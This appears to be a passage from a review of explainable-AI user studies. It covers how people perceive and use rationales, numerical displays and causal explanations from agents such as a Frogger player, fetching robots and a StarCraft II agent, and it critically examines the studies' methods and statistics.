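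The researchers first asked participants an open-ended question about what the most important difference between the systems was and why it mattered. From their own reading, the researchers already thought that the focused-view rationales were concise and local and the complete-view ones detailed and broad. They wanted to find out whether people who knew nothing about the generators would describe the rationales the same way.

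Users largely perceived the intended differences. Every participant mentioned the level of detail and clarity, and many connected it with planning. One thought that the focused-view system acted "in the spur of the moment", while the complete-view system seemed to "try to think it through". Participant 24 wrote that the most important difference was the "scope of events" that the rationales covered. The designers had varied how much of the board each generator received, and this participant nearly identified that difference from the text alone.

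The agreement about "detail and clarity" is less precise than it sounds because the phrase combines two qualities. Participants generally found the complete-view rationales more detailed but the focused-view ones easier to read. Participant 24 called the focused-view rationale "extraordinarily vague", but also thought the complete-view one was less focused.

Participant 24 was right about the rationales. But a user who notices that the text covers more could easily conclude that the agent considers more. That may not be true, because the generator has no access to the agent's reasons.

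### How much the answers prove

The open question was a good choice because a list of options such as "short-term" and "long-term" would have suggested the designers' distinction to participants. When people who know nothing about the generators make that distinction unprompted, it must be visible in the text.

But the question also implied that there was an important difference, and people who compare any two sets of five explanations will usually find one. The researchers could have checked for this by training the same generator twice and asking a separate group to compare the two versions' explanations. If that group had also described one system as thinking further ahead, the answers about the original pair would be much weaker evidence that users perceived the intended difference.

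The researchers also coded the answers themselves, knowing what they hoped to find. They used the five components from the perception study, which already included strategic detail. They reported that every participant mentioned detail and clarity, but almost any comment about two explanations would fit that category. They did not say how many answers mentioned planning, which would have been more telling.

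Length, scope and fluency also varied together. The complete-view rationale is longer in three of the four published pairs and the same length in the fourth. Someone who always picked the longer text as the complete-view one, and guessed when the lengths were equal, would get 3.5 out of 4 right on average. The mistaken word "law" would also reveal which rationale is which in both river pairs.

Researchers can rule out some of these cues before they run a study or when they analyse it. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a language model wrote reasons for choosing products such as coffee and hotel rooms. The researchers compared the texts' length, sentence count and vocabulary to check that the versions did not differ in incidental ways. They also found leftover text from the model in six explanations and excluded the six people who had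 seen them, leaving 529 participants. Similar screening would have caught "law" in the *Frogger* rationales.

Seeing both styles at once probably made the contrast easier to notice. In *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026), 32 people each read and described one language model's explanation of a plan that divided building work between robots and a human worker. Of the 19 people whose explanation was meant to be highly detailed, 12 called it a summary. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to judge detail without something to compare it with. Tone was easier to judge, and 26 of the 32 identified it correctly.

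The result for detail was less stark with a farming plan, where 13 of the 19 recognised the detailed version. All 19 were experts in AI, finance or management, so some may have called a long text a summary because they were used to longer ones. Still, someone who uses an agent at home will probably see only one style of rationale, and may not think of it as detailed or brief.

In a stronger test, people would sort new rationales without knowing which generator produced them. Researchers could train several generators of each style, correct the transcription errors and match the rationales for length. Participants would see a few labelled examples and then classify rationales for new moves, one at a time. If they were guessing between two equally common styles, their error rate would be 50%. If they sorted well only when the lengths differed, they had probably noticed length.

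### Three robots and two kinds of viewer

Users perceived the intended differences fairly well in the *Frogger* study, but not in a later study by some of the same researchers (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024). *The Who in XAI* reused the three robots that fetch food for people trapped in a dome, but this time the robots crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They again made identical moves, which came from a single Q-learning agent.

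The researchers designed only the first of the three robots to give reasons, and included the other two for comparison. When the robots had to wait, the first explained that it needed a break between the boulders. The second announced, "I will stand still." The third displayed five Q-values, one for each possible action, without saying what they were.

The participants were 96 students from a university AI course, who had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, and 83 people recruited online who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education level. After watching each of the three robots succeed and fail, participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how willing they would be to give the robot a second chance, and explained each ranking.

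| Quality | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Rationales above the other two | Rationales and announcements above numbers |
| Friendliness | Rationales, then announcements, then numbers | Rationales, then announcements, then numbers |
| Intelligence | Rationales, then numbers, then announcements | No detectable preference |
| Second chance | Rationales above the other two | Rationales and announcements above numbers |
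| Understandability | Rationales, then announcements, then numbers | Rationales and announcements above numbers |

The AI students preferred rationales to announcements on all five qualities. The other group showed a significant preference only on friendliness, where the rationale robot's jokes may have helped. The difference on understandability, where a reason should help most, was not significant (p = 0.187).

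People without an AI background may still have preferred one of the two robots. The p-value for giving a second chance was 0.083, and a larger group might have shown a clear preference. The two groups did not differ detectably in how highly they ranked the rationale robot, but they did differ over the others. Compared with the AI students, people without an AI background had about twice the odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, while the AI students had about twice the odds of ranking the numerical robot higher. Rationales seem to have kept their appeal, but for non-experts a plain announcement came closer to matching it than the designers expected.

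### Two reasons for faith in numbers

The AI students found the numerical robot harder to understand than the announcing one, yet ranked it as more intelligent. Many took the numbers as a sign that it was following an algorithm. One student did not understand the robot's method but said it was visibly calculating, whereas the announcing robot showed no sign of making decisions.

All three robots followed the same algorithm, so the numbers were not evidence of a better algorithm. A few students worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, and fewer guessed that the numbers were utilities. But even with labels, Q-values don't explain why the agent expects more reward from one action than from another.

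Some people without an AI background reached a similar conclusion because they could not understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision and thought words were more subjective.

Ehsan and colleagues explain both reactions as heuristics, or mental shortcuts. The students assumed that mathematics means logic, and the other group assumed that something too hard to understand must be clever. The rankings support the first explanation more strongly. The group without an AI background ranked the numerical robot lower than the others on four qualities. On intelligence they did not rank it lower, but they did not rank it detectably higher either. Their written comments show that some of them were impressed by numbers they couldn't understand, but not how many.

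### Uses the designers had not planned

Participants also found uses for the two robots that were not supposed to explain anything. The researchers call this appropriation, which means using a design in ways its makers did not intend.

People without an AI background took the announcements as confirmation that the robot was working properly, for example when it said it would go right and then did. Some also took its brevity as a sign of confidence, reasoning that a robot that knows what it is doing doesn't need to say much.

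The AI students expected to use the numbers to debug the robot after a failure, even if they couldn't interpret them yet. One said that, as an engineer, they wanted to fix things, and that numbers could be manipulated in a way language could not.

The first of these uses is sensible, because anyone can check whether an announced move matches the actual one, and a mismatch would reveal a fault. The students' plan is harder to defend, because they had only unlabelled numbers and never had to repair anything. With labels and many more examples, though, Q-values could help an engineer find situations where an agent misjudges its options.

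AI background may not explain all of the differences between the groups. One group was students at a single university and the other was paid online workers, and the researchers acknowledge that they may also have differed in their experience with technology or their use of AI. But the main finding doesn't depend on comparing the groups, since within the student group, participants ranked a robot they found harder to understand as more intelligent. Another limitation is that the researchers interpreted the written answers themselves, as in the *Frogger* study.

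People can notice a feature of an explanation and draw a conclusion from it that the designer didn't intend. They can also miss a distinction the designer cares about, as when users of Kulesza and colleagues' music recommender failed to tell sound explanations from complete ones.

### Explanations for a stated audience

Designers can now ask a language model for two styles of explanation, for instance by naming a reader such as a child or an engineer. Researchers have tested whether people can tell which reader an explanation was written for.

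In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. For 400 questions, people who didn't know the intended level judged which level each answer suited. The majority judgement matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also hand-picked explanations from the web, and people matched 79% of those correctly.

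GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more uncommon words for more educated readers, averaging 4.6 sentences for elementary readers, 7.1 for high-school readers and 8.5 for graduates. But the answers' scores on a standard readability formula overlapped heavily across the three levels, and people judged most of them to be at high-school level.

Even an answer that seems right for a group may not suit its members. In a second experiment, the researchers showed readers with different educations GPT-4 answers that people had already matched to the correct level. An answer counted as informative if it introduced a new idea and connected it to something the reader already knew. For readers with graduate degrees in physics, the graduate-level answer was informative for only 19% of the questions.

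Similar problems appeared with models somewhat newer than GPT-4. Vázquez and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain plans to AI experts, experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. Five computer scientists then guessed the intended audience of 72 explanations. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building plan and 62.4% for the farming plan. The test was demanding because the researchers combined every audience with every level of detail, tone and format, so an explanation for non-experts could be long and formal.

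In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) built a chat interface with a slider for choosing among five levels of complexity, from college student to senior researcher. Sixteen people tried it with answers from GPT-5 mini, and 10 said the levels needed to be more distinct. Participants associated complexity with jargon, the amount of information and length, so the researchers measured all three in several models' answers to 98 scientific questions.

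Length was the only property the models controlled reliably. GPT-5.1's answers became longer at every step for 98% of the questions, but the share of unfamiliar words rose at every step for only 5%. The best result on this measure of jargon was 46%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning. The standard is strict, since a model that got each of the four steps right 80% of the time would pass for only 41% of questions. When the audiences were further apart, ranging from child to expert, the best jargon result rose to 80%.

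Panigrahi and August found that a longer answer sometimes had less information and jargon than the next shorter one, because the model had used the space to explain a term in simpler language. That may help a beginner, but someone moving the slider towards "senior researcher" wants the opposite. Anyone who asks a model for a "detailed" rationale should therefore check that the extra words add information.

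Training can make the levels much easier to tell apart. In *Classroom AI*, Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026) trained six versions of GPT-4o mini, each on answers written for a different school level. They gave 108 people one answer from each version and asked them to assign each answer to a different level. People put about 88% of the pairs of answers in the intended order (Kendall's tau = 0.76, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match).

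However, the participants saw all six answers together and knew that each belonged to a different level. This is easier than judging one answer alone, as people did in *ELI-Why*, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The six levels also differed mainly in how hard the text was to read. Making a rationale cover more of an agent's reasoning is a different kind of change, and may be harder to train for.

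In *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) tailored explanations to professions instead. They identified features typical of each profession's writing and knowledge, then adjusted a model's internal activity towards those features as it wrote. Nine experts in biology, philosophy and game development judged the results, and this method tailored explanations significantly better than prompting alone.

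*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant for a business data platform that gave novices more detail and step-by-step directions, and gave experts shorter, more technical answers. Thirteen users rated how well its answers reflected their expertise on a five-point scale. The tailored version averaged 2.92 and the ordinary one 3.00, a gap equivalent to one person lowering one rating by a point. Users found the tailored version more helpful and relevant, so they may have liked the changes without recognising them as tailoring. However, a study of 13 people could easily miss a modest effect.

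## Why did users prefer the detailed rationales?

After the 65 participants in the preference study had described how the two styles differed, Ehsan and colleagues asked them which style made them more confident in the agent's ability to do its task. They also asked participants to imagine a companion robot that had just made a mistake, or had done something unexpected but not wrong, and to choose how it should explain itself. On each question, most participants chose the complete-view style (p < 0.001).

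| Situation | Focused-view | Complete-view | Share choosing complete-view | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 | 76% | 64% to 85% |
| A robot that has failed | 17 | 46 | 73% | 61% to 82% |
| Unexpected behaviour | 18 | 45 | 71% | 59% to 81% |

Each row adds up to 63, and the paper does not explain why two of the 65 participants are missing. Their absence hardly affects the result, because even if both had chosen the focused-view style every time, the smallest majority would still have been 45 out of 65, or 69%.

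The intervals show roughly how much the shares might differ in a larger group of similar people. For the confidence question, the share is 48 ÷ 63, or 0.76, and the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 63), or about 0.054. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range of 66% to 87%. The table uses Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples and gives 64% to 85%. Both ranges are well above 50%.

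These intervals cover the uncertainty from the choice of people, but not from the choice of the five moves. The same people produced all three majorities, so the majorities are not independent findings. Only three fewer people chose the detailed style for unexpected behaviour than for confidence, a difference too small to conclude that people want less detail after a surprise.

### What people wanted the detail for

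Many people mentioned planning when they explained their answers about confidence. One said that knowing the agent's plan "would allow me to catch mistakes earlier before it makes them". To catch mistakes this way, a user needs a mental model that predicts the agent's next few moves. Others took planning as a sign of competence, and one thought an agent that considered only the current step was "prone to mistakes".

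Later work supports the idea that people value early warnings. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared robots that explained failures afterwards with robots that predicted problems and explained them in advance. People had more trust in the robots that explained problems in advance and thought them more intelligent.

But a Q-learning agent does not store a plan. It uses its scores to choose one move at a time. A rationale that describes a plan might still predict the agent's moves if the scores happen to favour the same route. If the frog departs from the plan, that is not necessarily a mistake, because the agent may never have been following it.

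After a failure, people wanted to trace the fault and fix it. One participant wanted to know which steps led to the mistake so they could "fix a problem within that reasoning". Another wanted to "see how [a robot's] mind might be working". Both were asking for a structural mental model, one that includes how the robot reaches its decisions. For this purpose, most people cared more about detail than polish, and one said "the details made up for" the clumsier wording of the complete-view text.

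People also want explanations from real robots that fail. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched videos of a robot that could not hand over a cup slightly out of its reach. They wanted an explanation in every version of the video, including the ones where the robot shook its head. They hoped to use the explanation to fix the robot or change their request.

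These two uses need different kinds of explanation. A person who learns that the cup is out of reach can move it without understanding the robot's software, but to fix a fault in the robot's reasoning, they need an account of that reasoning. The *Frogger* generators had no access to the agent's scores, so a user who relied on their rationales might try to correct reasoning the agent never used.

After unexpected behaviour, people wanted a mental model that showed why an action that looked strange to them made sense from the robot's perspective. One hoped for "insight into the robot's thinking processes". The researchers had told them the action was not wrong, but a user at home would not know that and would need the explanation partly to decide whether anything had gone wrong.

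The focused-view generator received only the squares that the agent used, which is an advantage participants could not have known about. A complete-view rationale that mentions a distant log could mislead someone trying to see the board as the agent does.

The phrase "mental model" does not appear in the questions or in the participants' published comments. Ehsan and his co-authors used it to interpret what people wrote, which seems fair, since many wanted to know how the agent thinks. The word "stable" is harder to justify, because it appears only in the paper's abstract, without a definition, and the study did not test users' mental models.

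### What "context permitting" means

According to the abstract, participants preferred detailed rationales "context permitting". The paper does not define this phrase, but the comments in favour of short rationales suggest what it means. People associated brevity with confidence when a move was trivial. They also liked rationales that "anyone could understand", regardless of education. Some thought it would be easier to find the fault after a failure "by focusing on one step at a time".

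This last reason seems to contradict the majority, who wanted more detail after a failure, but each view could be right for a different kind of failure. If the frog hops under a truck, the mistake is obvious and a short rationale for that move may be enough. If it drifts off the screen on a log, the mistake may have been boarding that log several moves earlier, which a rationale for only the last move would miss.

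Ehsan and colleagues proposed that an agent could switch between styles. A companion robot would use focused-view rationales when short, simple ones were enough, then change to the complete-view style, or a mixture of both, after a failure or a surprise. They added that the right amount of detail also depends on the task, since a failure during a search-and-rescue mission calls for a different report from a "failure" while making music.

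The counts support only half of this proposal. The confidence question did not involve a failure or a surprise, yet it produced the largest majority for the detailed style. The argument for short rationales during routine work therefore depends on a minority's comments and on the reasonable guess that people would tire of long ones. How often an event has recurred might also be a better guide to how much detail to give than the type of event. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) compared a robot that always gave the same amount of detail with one that gave less as failures recurred.

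### When people want an explanation

A robot that switches styles has to detect when it has surprised someone. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, studied surprise with written scenarios about a household robot. In one, a user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is close to the cups but first goes to the dishwasher and opens it.

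The 33 participants, who were students and academics, each considered three to six scenarios and gave 120 responses in total. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95% interval 1.93 to 5.62). The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the researchers seem to have treated responses from the same person as independent.

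If the researchers entered the ratings as 1 to 5, their model implies that 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation. This rises to 71% at the next level of surprise and 89% at the middle of the scale. Surprise is a good sign that someone wants an explanation, but a robot that explained only surprising actions would leave some people without an explanation they wanted.

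Every scenario in that study involved an action the researchers expected to be surprising, but *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) also included ordinary successes. It showed 186 people 16 videos of robots succeeding, making errors or being unable to do something, and asked how the robot should respond. Explaining why it had acted as it did was always among the two highest-rated responses, except when the robot had behaved normally and succeeded. This is better evidence than the *Frogger* counts for keeping explanations short during routine work, because people could say that they did not want an explanation, while the *Frogger* participants could only choose between two styles.

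Wang and colleagues also designed a way for a robot to anticipate a user's surprise. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user expects next. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it to the list. The list is a very simple model of the user's mental model, based on the assumption that one explanation is enough for the user to expect the same action next time. The researchers built the system for a simulated household but did not test it with users.

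### Which details people value

In the same household study, people rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation on a five-point scale. The highest-rated kind gave the key facts behind the action, such as that the dishwasher door was closed, and averaged 4.38. Adding a redundant action reduced the average to 4.06. Long accounts of the robot's beliefs or intentions scored 3.88 and 3.34. Explanations that gave only the action or only a general goal scored 1.53 and 1.59. Unnecessary detail lowered ratings much less than leaving out the relevant facts did.

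Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, reached a similar conclusion with a system that reasons logically about the weather and illegal activity at sea. They simplified its explanations by removing trivial logical steps, background knowledge, or the rules connecting facts to conclusions. In an online study, 111 people compared simpler and more complex explanations of the same conclusion and usually rated the more complex one higher.

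Making an explanation more complex did not help when the added content was uninteresting. When the longer explanation added only trivial steps, its ratings did not differ detectably from those of the shorter one, and 65% of people said it contained no extra helpful information. About 75% said the same about added background knowledge, which in one case included the fact that 35 degrees is greater than 25. But people valued the connecting rules for making the explanation coherent. One participant liked an explanation of fog because it included the reason the listed conditions would cause fog.

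A detail that is obvious to one reader can be essential to another. One of five defence experts who also took part was glad to have the technical definition of "illegal fishing activities", which can apply even when no fish are involved. Blom and colleagues conclude that including the causes relevant to the reader matters more than whether an explanation is simple or complex. Their evidence is limited to preferences, and they used a more lenient threshold for statistical significance than usual (0.1 instead of 0.05).

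Which details are relevant also depends on the question a person has in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared full explanations with shorter ones that covered only why a machine did one thing instead of another. The 104 participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. They preferred the short explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, and had no significant preference in the other two.

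In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the short one explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that would have been an equally good reason to toss it. Winikoff suggests that people had not expected the robot to toss the pancake. If so, they were not asking why it used a spatula instead, which was the question the short explanation answered well.

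In both scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, those who had received it were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than those who had received no explanation. The full explanations may have been too long or complicated. People preferred a style that seems to have made others doubt a reliable machine, so their preferences were a poor guide to the style's effects.

Other studies also suggest that people do not always want the most detail. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), the highest-rated explanations balanced context with clarity. This evidence is fairly weak because their advantage on "sufficient detail" narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.058). In *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation*, people built their own explanations from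 a list of arguments and chose compact and minimal sets more often than the researchers' two baselines predicted. People may be more willing to accept extra detail when someone else has written it.

### Why complex explanations are satisfying

People also like detail in explanations of things other than agents' behavior. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, proposed that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. In one of their experiments, 523 people read about events such as a fictional baseball team's bad seasons, described with either one detail or three. They then rated an explanation that an earlier participant had written.

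People were generally more satisfied with more complex explanations, especially for more complex events. Each extra point of complexity, on a 10-point scale, increased satisfaction by 0.52 points on a 9-point scale when the event had three details, and by 0.24 points when it had one. This fits the comments about trivial moves in *Frogger*, since a step along a clear road needs less explaining than a jump between moving logs. But Ehsan and his co-authors tallied only overall choices between the styles, so we can't tell from their counts whether people wanted more detail when the frog was crossing the river.

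Most explanations gave one or two causes, and the more complex ones generally described those causes in more depth rather than adding more. The writers had to invent the causes because the team was fictional and the description did not say why it was losing. People were more satisfied with the elaborate explanations even though nobody could know whether they were true.

The way an explanation connects its causes can also make it seem complete. Korman and Khemlani, in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, asked people to judge explanations of imaginary things, such as a factory machine called a Zindo. In their second experiment, 50 people rated completeness from 1 to 5. Chains, in which one event causes a second, which causes a third, averaged 3.26. Explanations in which two causes have the same effect averaged 2.83, and those in which one cause has two effects averaged 2.64.

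Korman and Khemlani argue that a chain seems complete because people can represent it with a single mental model. They use the term for a small simulation of one possible sequence of events, not for a lasting picture of how a system works. The complete-view rationale for moving right has this kind of chain, since the move puts the frog nearer the centre, which gives it more time to react to cars. A user could follow that sequence and feel that they understood the agent. But the Zindo explanations also seemed more complete when they formed a chain, even though the researchers had assigned their causes and effects at random.

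## Does more detail give users a more accurate mental model?

Extra detail can improve a user's mental model by ruling out ways the agent might work. Suppose a user watching an agent play *Frogger* is considering two rules it might follow: step forward if the next cell is clear, or step forward only if the next two rows are clear. When both rows are clear, the frog steps forward under either rule, so the user can't tell from the move alone which one the agent follows.

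The rationale "The path in front of me was clear" fits both a policy of checking one row ahead and a policy of checking two. A more detailed rationale, such as "The next two rows were clear", suggests the two-row policy. The difference matters when the next row is clear but a truck blocks the row beyond it, because a frog with the one-row policy would step forward while one with the two-row policy would wait.

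### When a rationale counts as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the detailed rationale should change the user's mind. If *R* is the rationale, the probability of the two-row policy after reading it is

*P*(two-row | *R*) = *P*(*R* | two-row) × *P*(two-row) / [*P*(*R* | two-row) × *P*(two-row) + *P*(*R* | one-row) × *P*(one-row)]

In an invented example, the user starts out thinking the two policies are equally likely. The generator mentions the second row 80% of the time if the agent follows the two-row policy, and 20% of the time if it follows the one-row policy. When a rationale mentions the second row, the probability that the agent follows the two-row policy is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8, so the user should now be 80% confident that the frog will wait when it meets the truck.

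This result depends entirely on the difference between 80% and 20%. If the generator mentions the second row 80% of the time under either policy, the calculation gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, the same probability the user started with. The rationale is just as detailed, but it provides no evidence about the policy.

The *Frogger* generators have this problem because they receive no information about how the agent chose its move. If two agents with different policies make the same move on the same board, the generator has no basis for giving them different rationales. A rationale therefore shouldn't make a user who has already taken in the board and the move more confident about which policy the agent follows. But a user who wrongly assumes the 80% and 20% figures will be 80% confident after one rationale, and over 98% confident after three if they treat the three as independent evidence.

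A rationale like this could still teach a newcomer about the game. Someone who learns that logs drift off the screen will get better at predicting any agent that plays sensibly, but not at predicting where this agent does something odd. An explanation must draw on how the agent actually works to help with that, as the explanations in several experiments have done.

### Seventeen people and a music recommender

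The music recommender that Kulesza and colleagues built first found the 15 people with the most similar tastes among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, and used their listening to pick 20 artists. It then used 100 decision trees to choose up to eight songs by those artists. Each tree sorts songs by a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness.

The 17 participants, none of whom had a computer science background, listened to their songs with paper explanations beside them. The researchers varied soundness by showing either the real decision trees or simpler substitutes, and completeness by changing how much of the rest of the system the explanations covered.

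| Group | Reasons given for each song | Coverage of the rest of the system | Mental model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete (4 people) | A sample of the real 100 trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty and an overview of the whole process | Three of the top four |
| Complete but less sound (4 people) | One tree with a single feature | The same | Second-highest average |
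| Medium on both (5 people) | One tree that approximates the 100 | 10 similar listeners and the system's certainty | Mostly near the bottom |
| Sound but incomplete (4 people) | A sample of the real 100 trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the worst |

Only people with the fullest explanations correctly described how the system chose songs, although the researchers had expected those explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. The highest score in the study was 8.4 out of 10. People in the two groups with complete explanations also made more correct comments about the features the recommender used (an average of 5.5 per person, against 4.3) and fewer incorrect ones (4.6 against 6.3).

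Some additions were much more useful than others. Half of the people who referred to the overview correctly described the recommendation process, a higher share than for any other sheet. The certainty figure seems to have been of little use, since only two people mentioned it. The complete-view *Frogger* rationales include no comparable overview.

The study has too few people to support firm conclusions. If the explanations had made no difference, one of the four groups would still have taken at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time. The scoring may also have favoured the fuller explanations, because correct statements raised a person's score and people given more facts had more correct statements to repeat.

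Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, partly because, as soundness increased, fewer people understood how the system chose artists. But no group received explanations that were low on both. Everyone with the least sound explanations had the overview, while half of those with the most sound ones did not. The missing overview could explain the drop in understanding, even if greater soundness did not contribute to it.

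Participants were also poor judges of the explanations they received. When they rated soundness and completeness separately on a 21-point scale, the two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average. The people with the one-feature tree gave the three lowest trust ratings. They correctly judged their explanations to be unsound, and one complained that the sheet kept going back to loudness. But they also thought important information was missing, although their explanations were among the most complete in the study.

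### Better descriptions of an agent, but not better predictions

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment that tested how well people could describe an agent and predict its actions. In a simple strategy game built for the study, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of the map at each decision. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. The 124 participants were students who had never taken an AI course.

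Like the *Frogger* agent, this one learned a score *Q(s, a)* for each action. The researchers split the score into six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*₆(*s*, *a*)

The interface displayed each part as a bar. In an invented example, attacking one fort might be worth 80 points for damage to the enemy and −30 for damage to allies, or 50 in total. Attacking another might be worth 60 and −5, or 55. The bars show that the agent prefers the second fort because it accepts less damage to the enemy to protect its allies, whereas the totals show only the preference. The food-fetching robot's unlabelled numbers did not show this kind of trade-off.

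Other participants saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a score. To make them, the researchers altered one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the score changed. One group saw the bars, one the maps, one both and one neither. Unlike the *Frogger* rationales, both displays came directly from the agent's calculations.

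After 14 decisions, participants described how the agent worked. Those who had seen both the bars and the maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The two displays seem to have helped with different things. Of the 46 people who said that the agent tried to maximize its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen the maps.

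The bars also exposed a fault in the agent. During training, it had sometimes attacked its allies at random, so it still predicted penalties for hurting allies when it was attacking enemies. Only eight people noticed, and all of them had seen the bars. This is good evidence that they had learned something about the agent itself, because knowing the game's strategy would not have revealed the fault.

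Before each decision, participants predicted which quadrant the agent would attack. They saw the explanation only afterwards, so they had to rely on what they had learned from earlier decisions. No group's predictions improved over the session, and none was consistently more accurate than the others.

At three of the decisions, participants who had seen both displays were the least accurate and those who had seen neither were the most accurate. At one of these, a participant who had seen neither display correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who had seen both tried to combine the agent's own health, whether each object was a friend or an enemy, and the enemies' health, and picked a different target. This person had learned from the displays several things that affect the agent's choices, but not how to weigh them.

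Explanations had little room to help at four of the 14 decisions, because at least 75% of the people without explanations already predicted correctly. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Everyone who had seen only the bars got one of these two wrong, apparently because they didn't know how much attention the agent paid to its own health. An average over all 14 decisions hides these differences, so Anderson and colleagues recommend examining each situation separately.

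Seeing both the bars and the maps also added more time than the sum of what each display added alone. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. Those with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. They presumably spent some time working out how the two displays fitted together.

### A causal explanation and its more detailed version

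In an experiment with the strategy game *StarCraft II*, explanations did improve people's predictions of an agent's actions, but the most detailed explanations did not produce the best predictions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a causal graph to explain the agent's actions. The graph is a diagram of how things in the game affect each other. For example, building supply depots allows more army units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings.

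The researchers drew the graph by hand, then used the agent's experience to estimate how strongly each action affected each quantity. Before testing it with people, they checked whether the completed graph could predict the agent's next action. In *StarCraft II*, it did so up to 94.7% of the time. This check was sensible because an explanation that cannot predict an agent's actions is unlikely to help a person predict them.

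To stay short, the explanations included only the first link in the causal chain, which gives the immediate reason for an action, and the last, which gives the goal. When someone asked why the agent had not built barracks, the answer was that it was trying to get more supply depots so that it could destroy more units and buildings.

The experiment had 120 participants, split evenly among four groups. One group received these causal explanations, and another received a more detailed version whose graph also included the agent's individual low-level actions. A third was told only which quantity an action was likely to increase, and the last received no explanation. Participants watched five clips, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new ones. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

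| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant quantity only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. The causal explanations raised the average by about 2.4 points (p = 0.006), roughly the gain from correcting one wrong prediction. People given the detailed version did not score detectably higher than people given no explanation (p = 0.097).

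The result contradicts the idea that more detail reliably helps, but it doesn't show that the added detail did harm. The 95% interval for the difference between the two causal versions runs from 2.6 points in favour of the simpler one to 1.1 points in favour of the detailed one. Both versions already contained the reason and the goal, so the low-level actions may have added little that would help someone choose between possible next moves.

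The graph also describes what actions do in the game, so some of the improvement may have come from learning *StarCraft II* rather than learning about the agent. Participants did slightly worse on the half of the test clips that showed behaviour they had not seen explained and had to infer by combining earlier explanations.

*CausalXRL* (2026) uses a harder test, in which participants choose among eight possible strategic plans. If the plans are equally likely, guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time. The control group can look back at earlier states of the game, while the other participants get causal diagrams instead. This is a fairer comparison than giving the control group nothing, since users without explanations could spend that time watching the agent.

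### More information in fewer conditions

The largest improvements come from a study of teams of agents, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026). The study explained the behavior of robots on a search-and-rescue mission. Each robot acts on what it can detect nearby, no robot can see the whole plan, and the order of the tasks can vary between runs.

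Their explanations separate what must happen from what may happen. If a user asks when two robots will complete a task, the system might answer that another task must come first and that a third may also have to come first. The comparison method explained each robot separately, merged the results and left out anything uncertain.

Twenty-one people used both kinds of explanation to answer prediction questions about when robots would do a task, why they would not do it, and what they would do next. They answered significantly more questions of all three types correctly with the new explanations. The average gain was more than twice the standard deviation of the individual gains, which is very large for a study of this kind. Participants took no longer to answer with the new explanations and rated them higher for understanding, satisfaction and five other qualities.

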